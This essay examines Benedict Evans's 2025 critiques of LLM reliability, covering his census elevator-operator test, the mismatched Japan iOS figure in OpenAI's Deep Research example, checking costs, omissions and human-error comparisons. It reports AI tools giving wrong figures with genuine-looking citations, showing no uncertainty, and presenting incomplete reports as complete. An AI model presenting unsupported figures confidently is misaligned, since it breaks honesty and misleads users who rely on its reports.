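# Benedict Evans on whether better AI models are more useful

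## Why does Evans doubt that a better model is a more useful one?

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst in New York. According to the newsletter Stratechery, he began in investment banking, focusing on telecoms, and was a partner and analyst at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2014 to 2020. In January and February 2025 he published two essays that ask whether steady improvement in AI models makes them more useful for work where the answer has to be right.

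The models here are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A developer trains an LLM on large amounts of text, and the model then answers by predicting likely continuations. Its output is probabilistic, meaning that it is usually plausible but can vary between attempts and is sometimes wrong. A database query, by contrast, is deterministic and returns exactly the same result each time it runs on the same data. An LLM's error rate is the share of its answers, or of the facts within one answer, that are wrong. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

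The distinction between capability and reliability helps explain Evans's argument, although he uses neither as a term in the January essay. Capability is what a model can do, which testers usually measure by its average or best score on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently the model gets a task right, and so how far a user can depend on a result without checking it. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a passage on his blog about a "capability-reliability gap", which gives the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The app is capable of delivering dinner, but it fails too often for users to depend on it.

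### Three kinds of task

In *Are better models better?*, Evans writes that new models come out every week and people ask whether he has tried them, but he wonders how he would tell if one were better. He can't learn from benchmark scores what he can do now that he couldn't do before, and a private file of logic puzzles is just a home-made benchmark. Trying each model on his own work is more practical, and when he does, he finds that "better" means different things for different tasks.

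For some tasks, quality is a matter of degree. Evans shows what four successive versions of the image generator Midjourney produced from one prompt, and the pictures improve, but none of them is wrong. In other tasks the model can make mistakes, but the user can see and fix them, as with a draft email or a list of ideas for what to cook. For both kinds of task, a better model is straightforwardly more useful.

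Evans also considers dull, slow work that has a right answer but that traditional software can't do. He says he can't use an LLM for this "at all" when a mistake would matter and he has no easy way to find it, either because he isn't an expert in the subject or because he would have to repeat the work to check it.

This sorting explains why Evans puts software development and marketing first. He thinks they are the two fields where generative AI has clear early product-market fit, meaning that it meets a need well enough for many people to keep using it. Marketing copy may have no wrong answer, and a company that asks for a few hundred words about its own product will spot any false claim. Code very often does have a wrong answer, but a programmer can run it and test it. So whether an LLM suits a task depends on the time and expertise needed to check its answers, rather than on whether those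 answers can be wrong. Evans compares the models to "infinite interns". A hundred interns will hand in some bad work, and somebody has to check it all, but that is still better than doing everything from scratch.

A little arithmetic, which is not in the essay, shows how much work the checking cost does. Suppose a job takes D hours by hand, checking the model's version takes C hours, and repairing a wrong answer takes F hours. If the model is right with probability p, a user who checks everything saves on average

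D − C − (1 − p)F

hours. For a draft email C is tiny, so the user saves nearly all of D, and a higher p saves a bit more. Now take a figure that the user can confirm only by looking it up again. C is then about as large as D. F is close to zero, because the check has already turned up the right figure. The saving is roughly D − C, which is nothing, and p has dropped out of the sum. For this user a model that is right 95% of the time is worth no more than one that is right 80% of the time.

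The argument holds only for people who keep checking. Once p is high enough that a user can sensibly stop checking and accept the rare undetected error, they save all of D at once. On this reading, usefulness for such tasks stays flat as accuracy improves, then jumps. The level of accuracy at which it jumps depends on how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

### The elevator-operator test

Evans illustrates the problem by asking how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980, the kind of question he often has to answer. The US Census published the figure, 21,982, on page 17 of a PDF. He put the question to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, in ChatGPT.

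When Evans asked ChatGPT for the figure without any guidance, it gave a specific but wrong number and no source. When he pointed it to the primary source, it gave a different wrong number, this time with a list of sources that really did come from the Census. The first link led to the correct PDF. Evans also gave it the PDF, explained exactly where to look, and asked for a web search, but none of these steps produced the right figure.

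The wrong number bothers Evans less than the lack of any sign that it was wrong. The second attempt is the worst in this respect, because a careful user who clicked the link would have found a genuine census document and might well have stopped there, more confident in a false figure. Evans grants that a paid subscription might have made a correct answer more likely, but that is of little use to someone who can't tell whether a given answer is correct.

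This is thin evidence about LLMs in general because it covers only one question, one product and a handful of attempts. It can't yield an error rate, and Evans doesn't offer it as one. He also concedes that the useful criticism of his test is that he used a non-deterministic system for a deterministic task, as though an LLM were SQL (the standard language for querying databases), not that he chose the wrong prompts or model.

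When asked the same question, Claude replied that this looked like a request for a specific piece of information, that it would probably hallucinate, and that it would not try. Such a refusal is called abstention. Evans concludes from this that LLMs in general are very bad at knowing whether they are wrong, but very good at knowing whether they would probably be wrong. A single refusal is not enough evidence for the second half of that claim. But if it were true, it would matter a great deal to his argument, because a model that declined most of the questions it was going to get wrong would let users trust the answers it did give, even if it answered no more questions correctly than before.

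Willison raised a more technical objection to the census example in an online discussion with Evans about the February essay. He suspected that the problem was how ChatGPT handled PDFs. He explained that when a user uploaded one, the software extracted any text in the file and passed it to the model. A scanned page is an image with no text to extract, so GPT-4o had probably never received the census table and had fallen back on its training data while appearing to answer from the document. Claude and Google's Gemini process the pages as images, and Willison posted a conversation in which Claude answered the census question correctly. He thought the test had exposed a serious failure by OpenAI and was a poor illustration of what models can do with a document.

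He called this a hunch, but it has good support. In *Open challenges for AI engineering*, a conference talk from the previous June, Willison (2024) warned that ChatGPT could not read scanned documents packaged as PDFs, even though the underlying model handled screenshots of tables and diagrams well. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*, a help page for a later feature, confirms that ChatGPT used to overlook images inside PDFs and could process them only if the user uploaded them separately.

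The diagnosis explains only part of the test's results. ChatGPT made up a number even when Evans asked the question without supplying a PDF. Nor does a failure to extract text explain why ChatGPT gave a figure instead of reporting that it couldn't read the page. Willison himself counted the invented answer as part of the failure.

Evans replied that he had no way to know about this failure while using the product. He also didn't know whether Claude would get such a question right every time, or what else it might get wrong. Willison agreed that the first point was a real problem. In his talk he had asked the audience when it is effective to upload a PDF to ChatGPT, and had admitted that he didn't know, even though he had used the product since its launch. OpenAI's fix made the rules even more complicated. According to the help page, only customers on the Enterprise plan got the new feature,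 and even for them ChatGPT read some stored files as text only. Two people could therefore get different results from uploading the same census PDF to the same model, and they would need the help page to find out why.

So the objection defeats one reading of the test, that LLMs can't pick a number out of a table, but it doesn't answer Evans's complaint about the user's position. Willison's own practice suggests a partial solution, however. He told Evans that he had come to trust the best models to answer questions about information he had given them directly, and that he disliked products that hide what the model has been given. People who know this rule can predict where errors are likely and have less to check, but most people who type a question into ChatGPT don't know it.

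### Can a model that doesn't "do 'right'" become right?

The test reflects Evans's broader claim that these models "don't do 'right'". They are statistical systems that produce what a good answer would probably look like, and a better model gives a closer approximation. Evans distinguishes this from a model that knows it should find a column labelled 1980 and a row labelled "elevator operators".

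But Evans leaves the future open, and thinks no theory exists that could settle the matter. Understanding may emerge as developers build larger models. The models may instead keep getting closer to the target without quite reaching it, like the runner in Zeno's paradoxes who keeps covering half of the remaining distance. If they end up being right 99.99% of the time, it may not matter whether they understand. Or the field may need one or more unknown theoretical breakthroughs. The "reasoning" in OpenAI's o3, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, may or may not be a path to a solution.

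These futures are hard to reconcile with the unqualified statement that models don't do "right". If that statement describes LLMs in general, understanding can't simply emerge from a bigger one. But it may describe only the models of January 2025, in which case we can infer little from it about later ones. The second reading fits the essay better, since Evans limits his claim about error rates with "for the time being" and "as far as we know".

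The 99.99% future is the most awkward of them for the essay because it separates how a model arrives at an answer from whether anyone can depend on it, which the elevator test treats as one question. A purely statistical system that is wrong once in ten thousand answers still doesn't "do right" in Evans's sense, but a researcher would use it for most purposes without hesitation. By allowing for this future, Evans accepts that a low enough error rate can make a model dependable. This weakens his contrast between better answers and right ones, which becomes a question of how good is good enough. His practical argument holds without the stronger contrast, as long as errors are frequent enough to matter and the user can't see them.

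Evans's qualifications are easy to overlook, and he omits them from his own one-line summary of the essay. There he says that many questions have only right answers and that "these models can't do that", which is stronger than anything he argues in the text. Thoresson (2025), in *Are better models better?*, a short post that recommends the essay and shares its title, quotes the passage in which Evans calls error rates a fundamental property of the technology "as far as we know". Thoresson then concludes that better engineering cannot solve many of the difficulties of using LLMs, because LLMs are inherently probabilistic, whereas Evans had said only that nobody yet knew.

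### What to build in the meantime

Not knowing is a practical problem because people have to design products now. In a July 2024 passage that Willison collected under *5 posts tagged “benedict-evans”*, Evans had already argued that LLMs look like better databases but are wrong often enough that a company can't just give users a raw prompt and a raw output, and has to build a good deal of product around the model.

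The January essay describes two ways to combine an LLM with traditional deterministic software. Most companies that were then trying to automate back-office work put the LLM inside the traditional software, which uses the model for one step and controls its inputs and outputs. Evans compares this to putting a horse in harness. In the other arrangement, the LLM directs the deterministic software. It chooses which queries to run in, say, SAP, a widely used business software system, and SAP retrieves the figures. This is one way to understand "agentic" systems, in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions.

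Evans doesn't choose between the two designs, which fail in different ways. With the model in harness, its mistakes stay within a step that the designer has planned for, but the product can do only what the designer foresaw. With the model on top, a database returns the exact number for whatever query it receives, but the query may be for the wrong year or the wrong category of worker. That could still be a gain, since a person can read one query much faster than they can redo a search, provided the product shows the query and the person understands it. In the follow-up essay, *The Deep Research problem*, Evans puts the designer's choice more starkly, asking whether a company should build products that presume the model will sometimes be wrong or products that presume people can rely on it. He says people knew in principle which limitations of PCs, the web and smartphones could change, but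 they don't know this about LLMs.

The elevator question may also be the wrong one to ask of an LLM. Evans draws on the theory of disruption, which holds that an important new technology is often bad at what mattered to the previous generation of technology and succeeds by doing something else. Nobody should have judged the Apple II, an early home computer, by whether it could match a mainframe's uptime. PCs mattered at the start for other reasons, even if a bank could perhaps run on them twenty years later.

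People's expectations can also change. In 2005 a Motorola executive told Evans that people who broke an iPod by dropping it blamed themselves, while people who broke a phone that way blamed the manufacturer, even when the hardware inside was the same. A few years later, people accepted phones that broke when dropped and needed charging every day, because they got something new in exchange. After fifty years of consumer computing, people expect computers to be right, and Evans wonders what they might get in return for giving up that expectation.

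If the comparison holds, LLMs could be enormously valuable even while they keep failing his test. But people can use it to excuse almost any shortcoming until somebody names the "something else", and Evans admits that he doesn't think anyone has. It also doesn't help a company that is selling a product to do the old task. Within weeks OpenAI was selling one, Deep Research, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report with sources. On its product page, Evans found a table about smartphones that he could check.

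## What did Evans find wrong in OpenAI's Deep Research example?

OpenAI launched Deep Research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers, who could run up to 100 queries a month. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" in tens of minutes, instead of the many hours a person would need. It aimed the product at people in finance, science, policy and engineering who need precise, reliable research.

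Deep Research ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for browsing the web and analysing data. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks were hard problems that required a web browser and Python code, and the model learned from them to plan a search, read what it found, and backtrack when a lead failed. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document from later that month, adds that the model could read a user's files and write code to analyse data.

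OpenAI published part of a run in which the model had to identify a compound from a 2012 article in the journal *Scientific Reports*. The model searched, had trouble with a web page, looked for a cached copy, excluded articles on the wrong subject, and widened the search. Users could read a summary of the model's steps in a sidebar or do something else during the 5 to 30 minutes a report took. The finished report came with citations, which OpenAI said would make it easy to verify.

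OpenAI listed the product's limitations on the same page. Deep Research could hallucinate facts, though less often than earlier ChatGPT models in OpenAI's internal tests. It could also have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and it often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Evans doesn't mention this list, but his check found examples of almost all of these problems.

### The figure for Japan

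The announcement had six sample reports, and Evans looked at the business one because he knows the smartphone market well. The prompt asked for "adoption rates" of iOS (the iPhone's operating system) and Android (Google's, which runs on most other phones) in twenty large economies. It also asked how many people there wanted to learn another language, how mobile phone use had grown, and where to launch an iPhone translation app. For comparison, OpenAI printed GPT-4o's answer, which had a warning that the data were limited and a few figures, but no table. Deep Research filled in a table for all twenty countries.

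Evans thought the table looked great and had saved hours of compiling. Then he checked it as he would before giving it to a client. He started with Japan, where Deep Research put iOS at 69% and Android at 31%. A note under the table credited the phone figures to "StatCounter/Statista data (2023–24)".

Statcounter measures web traffic, and Evans found that it had not shown 69% for over a year. Statista republishes other organisations' data and tries to make readers register or pay for access. After some effort, Evans traced its figure for Japan to the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which had iOS at 36% and Android at 63%, nearly the reverse of what Deep Research had reported. He also found a Japanese regulator's report that put iOS at about 47%. A summary by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, *Japan FTC Published Report on Mobile OS and App Distribution Sector Inquiry*, gives the same split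 and identifies the regulator as the Japan Fair Trade Commission.

Evans doesn't say what Statcounter did show, so the table below uses its reading for December 2022.

| Source of the figure for Japan | What it measures | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | "Market share", undefined | 69% | 31% |
| Statcounter, December 2022 | Web page views | 67% | 33% |
| Kantar, through Statista | Probably sales of new phones | 36% | 63% |
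| Japan Fair Trade Commission, 2022 | Phones in use | 47% | 53% |

### An ambiguous question, poor sources and a wrong number

Evans's check turned up three separate faults, and they are not equally serious.

The question was ambiguous. "Adoption" could mean sales of new phones, the installed base (all the phones in use), the share of use, or the share of spending on apps. In Japan the choice makes a large difference, since iPhones were a minority of phones in use in 2022 but produced two-thirds of page views. Estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app sales, imply that Apple's App Store took about 60% of what people in Japan spent in the Apple and Google stores in 2021. Evans treats the installed base as the relevant number here, but a company launching an app might care more about spending. Deep Research labelled its columns "market share" without specifying the measure.

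Evans also objects to the sources. One measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share of phones because people use expensive phones more. He says that citing Statista, another of them, is like giving "a Google search result" as the source. He regards using either one as a mistake he would explain to an intern.

Evans wasn't sure what Kantar's figures tracked. They move by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, and shares of phones in use don't normally change that fast. Worldpanel's *iPhone 16 secures top-selling global smartphone model in competitive holiday period*, a later release from the same research business, discusses its operating-system data in terms of quarterly sales. If the Japanese series also counts new phones sold, that would explain the swings.

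Evans describes the regulator's figure as coming from its own survey, but the regulator took it from a survey by a research institute of NTT Docomo, a Japanese mobile operator. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it shows how easily even an expert can credit a number to the organisation that repeated it, which is close to Evans's complaint about Statista.

The most damaging fault is that the number didn't match the sources cited for it, which Evans describes as the model failing "on its own terms". A reader can see the mismatch without any expertise in smartphones. Somebody could defend Deep Research on the other two points, because a person wrote the ambiguous prompt and analysts can disagree about which data to use.

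Evans describes the task as asking for a deterministic answer to a probabilistic question, using "probabilistic" loosely to mean imprecise. Deep Research first had to work out what the user probably wanted and which source would best supply it, and several answers to that are reasonable. It then had to copy the one correct figure from the source it chose. LLMs are good at guessing what people mean, unlike ordinary software, but Evans says they are bad at retrieving an exact value, which ordinary software does well.

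OpenAI's Deep Research example is a better test than the elevator-operator question, where Evans conceded that he was treating an LLM like a database. The Deep Research task required judgement, and OpenAI had chosen it to show what the product could do.

### Where did 69% come from?

Evans's case for a plain copying error is slightly weaker than he makes it sound. He says only that Statcounter hadn't shown 69% in over a year, and the note under the table covers 2023 and 2024. Deep Research may have found a real Statcounter figure from 2023 and printed it without a date, which is plausible because the December 2022 figure was 67%. In that case the 69% was out of date rather than invented, and most of the gap between it and the regulator's 47% comes from using web traffic to measure phones.

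That wouldn't explain the reference to Statista. The Kantar figure Evans found there is about 30 points below Statcounter's, so the two can't both support 69%. Statista carries data from many firms, and Deep Research may have used a different page. It may not have seen the Kantar figure at all, because at launch it could reach only the open web and files the user uploaded. None of these explanations would help a reader of the table, which credits Statista and Statcounter without giving a month or mentioning any conflict.

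The number also affected the advice. Deep Research named Japan first as a place to launch the app, partly because of "Japan's iPhone dominance". The regulator's figure makes iPhones a minority there, and Kantar's would put Japan between France (35%) and Germany (39%), two countries that Deep Research recommended "to a lesser degree". Japan may still be a good market for a paid iPhone app because people there spend so much in the App Store, but Deep Research didn't give the client that reason.

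### How much can one figure show?

Evans checked the figures for one country out of twenty, in one report, and he didn't run Deep Research himself. His check can't give an error rate, and the other nineteen rows could all be right. It also doesn't show whether a second run would have produced the same mistake. Evans doesn't say why he picked Japan, but someone who knows the market is likely to start with a number that looks odd, so it isn't a random sample either.

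The error is more telling because the example was an advertisement. OpenAI had good reason to choose a report that made its product look good, and it could have checked this one before publishing it. Either nobody did, or somebody did and missed the error. In February 2026 OpenAI added a note about new features to the top of the page, but the table below it still listed Japan at 69% iOS.

Other weaknesses are visible in the table itself. It should have shown what percentage of people wanted to learn another language. For Germany, France and Italy, it instead repeats a European figure, the 86% of people who think everyone should speak at least one foreign language. For Spain, it gives the share of people who learned one at school. GPT-4o had given a less impressive but more candid answer, that such percentages were "not readily available".

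Deep Research marked some of its numbers as estimates, including the phone shares for Turkey. Japan's 69%, which Evans found to be wrong, had only a "~" in front of it, like every other phone share in the table. A client who trusted the labels would have checked Turkey's numbers rather than Japan's.

Evans thinks the problem affects ten pages of prose as much as a table, because Deep Research will be only mostly right in both. That inference is reasonable given how the product works, but he tested only the number, which was easier to check.

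### What Evans concludes about AI products

One of Evans's two conclusions about the business of AI is that companies can't yet tell whether to design for a model that makes mistakes or for one that people can rely on. If Deep Research were reliable, a user could hand over the question and come back for the report, which is roughly what OpenAI offered at launch. A version designed around errors might instead ask the user what "adoption" means, put a dated source beside each figure, and point out where sources disagree.

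OpenAI later moved partway towards the second design. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict searches to sites they trust, follow the work as it happens, and interrupt it. These controls help users avoid poor sources if they already know which sites are good, but they don't ensure that the model copies the right number from those sites.

Evans also concludes that OpenAI and its rivals have no lasting advantage over one another except access to capital. He thinks they also lack product-market fit outside coding and marketing, and mostly offer a text box for the public and an API that lets other companies' software use the model. He sees Deep Research as an attempt to build something that customers would stay with. But a few days later Perplexity, an AI search company, claimed to have launched the same thing.

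The two conclusions are connected. Evans thinks the best way to manage errors at the time was to run the LLM inside other software that controlled how it was used. The company that makes that software can then swap one model for another, which makes the models a commodity. If models became reliable enough to use alone, their makers would have a better chance of keeping the customer. Evans says he has no idea which will happen. A rival's launch announcement is weak evidence that the two products were equally good. Some customers outside coding and marketing were also happy to pay. In Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value*, the analyst Ben Thompson called the product a bargain at $200 a month, even though one of its reports had missed a major company.

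Evans thinks Deep Research is useful. He says that if somebody asked him for a 20-page report on a subject he knew deeply, it would turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours, and he could fix all the mistakes. He borrows Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind, which takes people further for less effort but can't go anywhere by itself. He estimated the time saving and didn't measure it, and it seems to conflict with his complaint that checking every number in the table would take as long as compiling it. Both claims can hold only if an expert can recognize most of a report as correct without looking it up, and check just the doubtful parts.

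## Is a mostly correct report still worth having?

Evans expects people to answer his smartphone example by saying that the models keep getting better, which he thinks misses the point. If today's model gets a table 85% right and the next one gets it 91% right, he says the improvement "doesn't help me", because he can't trust a table with any mistakes in it. He says a model that was right 100% of the time would change everything, but he calls that a binary change in the nature of these systems and doesn't know whether it is possible.

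### Why a few errors can spoil a table

Evans offers no calculation, but a simple one supports him. If a table has 20 figures, and each independently has the same chance p of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is p to the power of 20.

| Chance that each figure is right | Average number of wrong figures | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 4% |
| 91% | 1.8 | 15% |
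| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

Raising accuracy from 85% to 91% removes 40% of the errors, but roughly five out of six tables still contain at least one error. Neither model is useful to someone who needs a flawless table and can't check it.

At 99.9% accuracy, only one table in fifty contains an error, and many clients would accept that. Evans asks for 100% here, but in January he had said 99.99% might be enough.

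Real errors tend to cluster, since one bad source can ruin a whole column. For the same average accuracy, clustering leaves more tables free of errors, though there may still be few of them. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, an AI tool copied data out of published studies with an average accuracy of 73%. Its accuracy on its best study was 88%, so it got no study entirely right.

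### How long does checking take?

Users can check and repair a table instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Suppose finding each of the 20 figures by hand takes 15 minutes, or five hours in all, and the tool produces the whole table in 10 minutes. Whether the tool saves time then depends mostly on how long the checking takes.

| Method (all times in minutes) | Tool | Checking | Repairs | Total | Saved |
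|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 15-minute check of every figure, any accuracy | 10 | 300 | 0 | 310 | −10 |
| 3-minute check of every figure, 85% right | 10 | 60 | 45 | 115 | 185 |
| 3-minute check of every figure, 91% right | 10 | 60 | 27 | 97 | 203 |

If a check takes as long as the original search, as Evans complains, the user saves nothing. If each figure links to the right page of a good source, so that a check takes three minutes, even the worse model saves about three hours. The better model saves another 18 minutes, because the user has fewer wrong figures to look up again. Better links that cut each check from three minutes to two would save slightly more, 20 minutes.

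Greater accuracy also helps when the user can tolerate errors. Someone who wants a first impression of twenty markets may not check any of the figures, and a report with two wrong figures is more useful to them than one with three.

A model that marked its doubtful figures could save time even where checking is slow. Suppose the model marks five figures as doubtful, including all three that are wrong. The user spends 15 minutes checking each one and finishes in 85 minutes, saving 215 minutes. But this works only if the unmarked figures can be trusted, and in OpenAI's smartphone table they couldn't be.

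In one pilot, a model's answers saved researchers time even though the answers had to be checked. A systematic review combines the results of many published studies, and someone has to copy the relevant data out of each one, a step called data extraction. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks, half of them with a model's answers to work from. The answers contained mistakes, but they helped the researchers find the right place in the paper. With the model's answers, the average task took 83 seconds instead of 114, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

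In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model agreed with human extractors about 90% of the time. Extraction with the model and a human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than a person working alone. In a randomized trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, participants averaged 27.5 minutes with an LLM and 34.5 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but each included only about ten extractions.

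These studies are small, but together they are evidence against the claim that a table with errors saves no time. They also make the tools look better than they would in deep research, because the reviewers had already chosen the papers. Someone checking a deep research report has to judge whether the source was the right one as well as whether the model copied it correctly, and Evans spent much of his effort on the choice of source.

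Reviewers can also find doubtful figures without relying on the model to mark them. Reviews often have two people extract the same data separately. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested two AI tools that scored between about 89% and 92%, and they propose that an AI tool replace one of the two people and that another person settle any differences. The disagreements show reviewers which figures to check, but this method still requires one complete human extraction and misses any error that the person and the tool both make.

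### What checking can't find

Checking each figure in a table finds errors but not omissions. Evans didn't have this problem, because OpenAI's prompt set the number of countries at twenty. Most research questions don't come with a list that shows when the answer is complete.

FutureSearch, an AI company, tested OpenAI's Deep Research on six questions whose answers the company already knew (*OpenAI Deep Research*, 2025). One question called for a table of the products sold by Check Point Software, a security company, and the kinds of cyberattack each one relates to. Deep Research listed 34 of 45 products and got 118 of 170 cells right. A user who corrected the other 52 cells would still have a table without 11 of the products, and nothing in it would show that they were missing.

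Willison (2025) raised this problem in a note that recommends and agrees with Evans's February essay. He thought users could catch most hallucinations by following the references, but couldn't easily tell when the tool's searches had missed crucial details.

An industry report that Deep Research wrote for Ben Thompson of Stratechery left out a major supplier, a private company with barely a web page. Thompson had written his most detailed prompt for this report, asking about the major players, the supply chain and the customers, and Deep Research answered every part. He knew about the missing company only because a friend worked in the industry. He called the report "completely wrong", although his complaint was about what it lacked.

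In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes asking Deep Research for a table, drawn from all available studies, of how vaccinated people's antibodies responded to one variant of the COVID-19 virus. The table was "somewhat underwhelming", he writes, even though his own team had published hundreds of such measurements the year before. The accompanying written summary was acceptable as an overview of a few papers.

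One participant in the online discussion of Evans's essay found Deep Research valuable even though its answer was incomplete. He was comparing the pay of village managers in the Chicago suburbs, and estimated that it did about 60% of the work but presented the result as complete. It found sources he hadn't known about and collected basic facts, such as the managers' names, that made his own checks easier. He also had a decent idea of where to find the pay figures for any given suburb, so he could fill the gaps himself, whereas Thompson's readers would have had no such help with the missing supplier.

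Omissions seem to be a general weakness of these tools. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a test of several LLMs on medical data extraction, found that the models' extractions were mostly right but consistently left out key information. Prompts written for the particular task raised the share of information found by up to 15%. Omissions make Evans's argument stronger than he made it, because a table can lack its most important row even if every entry in it is correct.

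### Which reports were worth having?

Some commenters in the online discussion thought Evans had picked the wrong kind of task. One, who had used up his quota of Deep Research reports, said he wouldn't build data tables with it but found it incredibly useful for text-based research. Kucharski's good summary and poor table fit that view. But a video game engineer in the same discussion judged about 80% of the insights from deep research tools in his field to be wrong. Errors in prose may be harder to notice than errors in a table.

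Thompson, Ethan Mollick and John Quiggin published trials on tasks they chose themselves, and they weren't responding to Evans. Thompson usually spends several hours preparing for an interview. Before talking to Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, he asked Deep Research for background on McDermott and the company. The questions it suggested were mediocre, and he did more reading afterwards, but the time it saved was worth the price of his monthly subscription. A mistake in those notes would probably have done little harm, since he was writing his own questions and McDermott could correct him.

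Apple's earnings were a harder test. Thompson first gave Deep Research a generic prompt, and then one that included the three conclusions he had already reached. The second report impressed him so much that he would have considered hiring a research assistant who had written it. But he had covered Apple for almost twelve years, and he learned nothing new from it.

This is a difficulty for Evans's idea that deep research tools are most useful to experts. Thompson knows Apple well enough to check a report on it at a glance, so he can also do without one. He had more to learn about the other friend's industry, but he needed inside information to see what was wrong with that report. The best user is probably someone who knows the subject well but doesn't have the material to hand. Evans seems to have this person in mind, since his example is an expert who doesn't already have 20 pages "sitting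 in a folder somewhere".

Mollick, a management professor, was in that position when he asked when startups should stop exploring and begin to grow. He writes in One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research* that he got a 13-page draft with six citations after five minutes. He saw no errors, though he couldn't guarantee there were none, and would have been satisfied with such work from a beginning PhD student. The links often opened a paper at the exact passage quoted, which made the draft quick to check. The chemist Derek Lowe, who tried Deep Research on a pharmaceutical question for *Science*, was more worried about readers who don't know the subject. He warned that the confident style never changes, so only someone who already knows the material will notice where it stops being reliable.

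In *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025), the economist John Quiggin describes a quick way to check Deep Research's answers. For a book on falling birth rates, he asks it about literature he doesn't know well and gets the identifying code for every article or book it cites. He finds each one immediately and reads the abstract or a review to confirm the summary. This saves him a lot of time compared with Google Scholar, which can miss work that doesn't match his search terms. The check is quick partly because he is happy to cite a paper for what its abstract states, and it wouldn't have caught the Japan figure.

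John Quiggin's next project, described in *Adventures with Deep Research* (2025), was a report on housework in single-person households. It started very well but then went badly. Deep Research missed a classic book on the subject but told him about a recent one he hadn't known. Then he noticed that the references were incomplete. As he tried to get a finished version, each new draft lost more material and was worse written, until he gave up and recovered the last good one from a backup. Evans says an expert "can fix all the mistakes" in a report, but the expert may have to do it by hand.

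The journalist Timothy B. Lee collected a wider range of opinions for *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (2025). He had 19 readers send him hard questions from their own fields, then sent each of them two reports, one from OpenAI and one from Google, without saying which was which. Seven said OpenAI's was at or near the level of an experienced professional. One of the seven, a retired architect, asked about building codes and got a 15,000-word checklist in 28 minutes. Most of the 19 thought a person would need at least ten hours to produce something comparable to OpenAI's report. Like the five hours in the calculation above, that is an estimate of the time needed to do the work by hand. It doesn't subtract the time needed to check the report.

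### Don't people make mistakes too?

Several commenters in the online discussion objected that Evans was holding Deep Research to a standard that people don't meet. One wrote that human work is never 100% correct, and that for any task some lower percentage is good enough. Another said he had to do a lot of work to verify the claims of even highly paid researchers. A third disagreed, and expected even a part-time student to copy facts from the literature with at least 99.99% accuracy.

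That last figure looks too optimistic. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) call data extraction "error-prone" in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, and the two medical researchers in the pilot got only 80% of it right on their own. Rejecting a model's table for being 91% right would be unfair if the alternative is a person's table that is no better.

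The usual answer is that human errors are easier to anticipate. People misread and misremember, but one participant argued that honest people don't make up sources and can usually explain how they went wrong. Another compared a car that breaks down 10% of the time with one that turns the opposite way 10% of the time.

This is a good answer when the user knows the person. An editor learns which analyst is careless with dates and checks that analyst's dates. But FutureSearch found it difficult to predict when Deep Research would fail. When asked for the origin of a much-quoted forecast of the cost of cybercrime, Deep Research found the original PDF from Cybersecurity Ventures but credited the forecast to Statista.

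The answer is weaker for work by strangers, which makes up most of what a researcher reads. Quiggin notes that academics often copy citations from earlier papers, sometimes in a long chain that leads back to a source that doesn't support the claim. His example is the advice to drink eight glasses of water a day. Users can also learn where a tool tends to go wrong. Thompson noticed that Deep Research often did worst on the most popular topics, where there is more low-quality material for it to find. So human errors are easier to anticipate mainly because people have more experience of particular colleagues, and that advantage should shrink somewhat as they get used to the tools.

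Evans's comparison with interns has a different weakness, which is that interns learn. Kucharski objects to similar claims about PhD students because supervisors train students so that they will improve. He thinks an AI scientist that always needed close supervision would be much less useful. Evans would have to explain the difference between web traffic and phones in use to an intern only once, whereas a Deep Research user has to put it in every prompt or check every report for the same mistake.

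### When do users stop checking?

By April 2025 Willison had begun to check less. For more than two years he had wanted an LLM that could do research, but earlier products invented so many details that he couldn't trust them. OpenAI had just released a version of o3 that could search the web while it reasoned. In *AI assisted search-based research actually works now*, Willison (2025) reported that he hadn't yet spotted a hallucination from it. He still expected mistakes, but thought he might skip his own fact-checking when the stakes were low.

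Willison was more enthusiastic in September, after OpenAI released GPT-5. *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (Willison, 2025) describes questions he asked on his phone while doing other things. ChatGPT identified a building he had photographed from a train and worked out why a station Starbucks had no cake pops. It found the University of Cambridge's legal name in 19 seconds and gave a link that confirmed it. But when it offered to put a restaurant on a map, it only drew a few crosses on a blank chart. Willison had mostly stopped using Deep Research by then, because ordinary ChatGPT search was faster. He still called the system "not entirely trustworthy", and went back to his laptop and dozens of open tabs for anything important.

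Neither post mentions Evans, but both count against his claim that only reaching 100% accuracy would matter. Willison stopped checking some answers while he still expected errors, because an undetected mistake about cake pops does no harm. He didn't use the model for a client's report, and his experience doesn't show that it was good enough for one. A user who checks less will also spot fewer hallucinations, so "I haven't spotted one" becomes weaker evidence that there are none.

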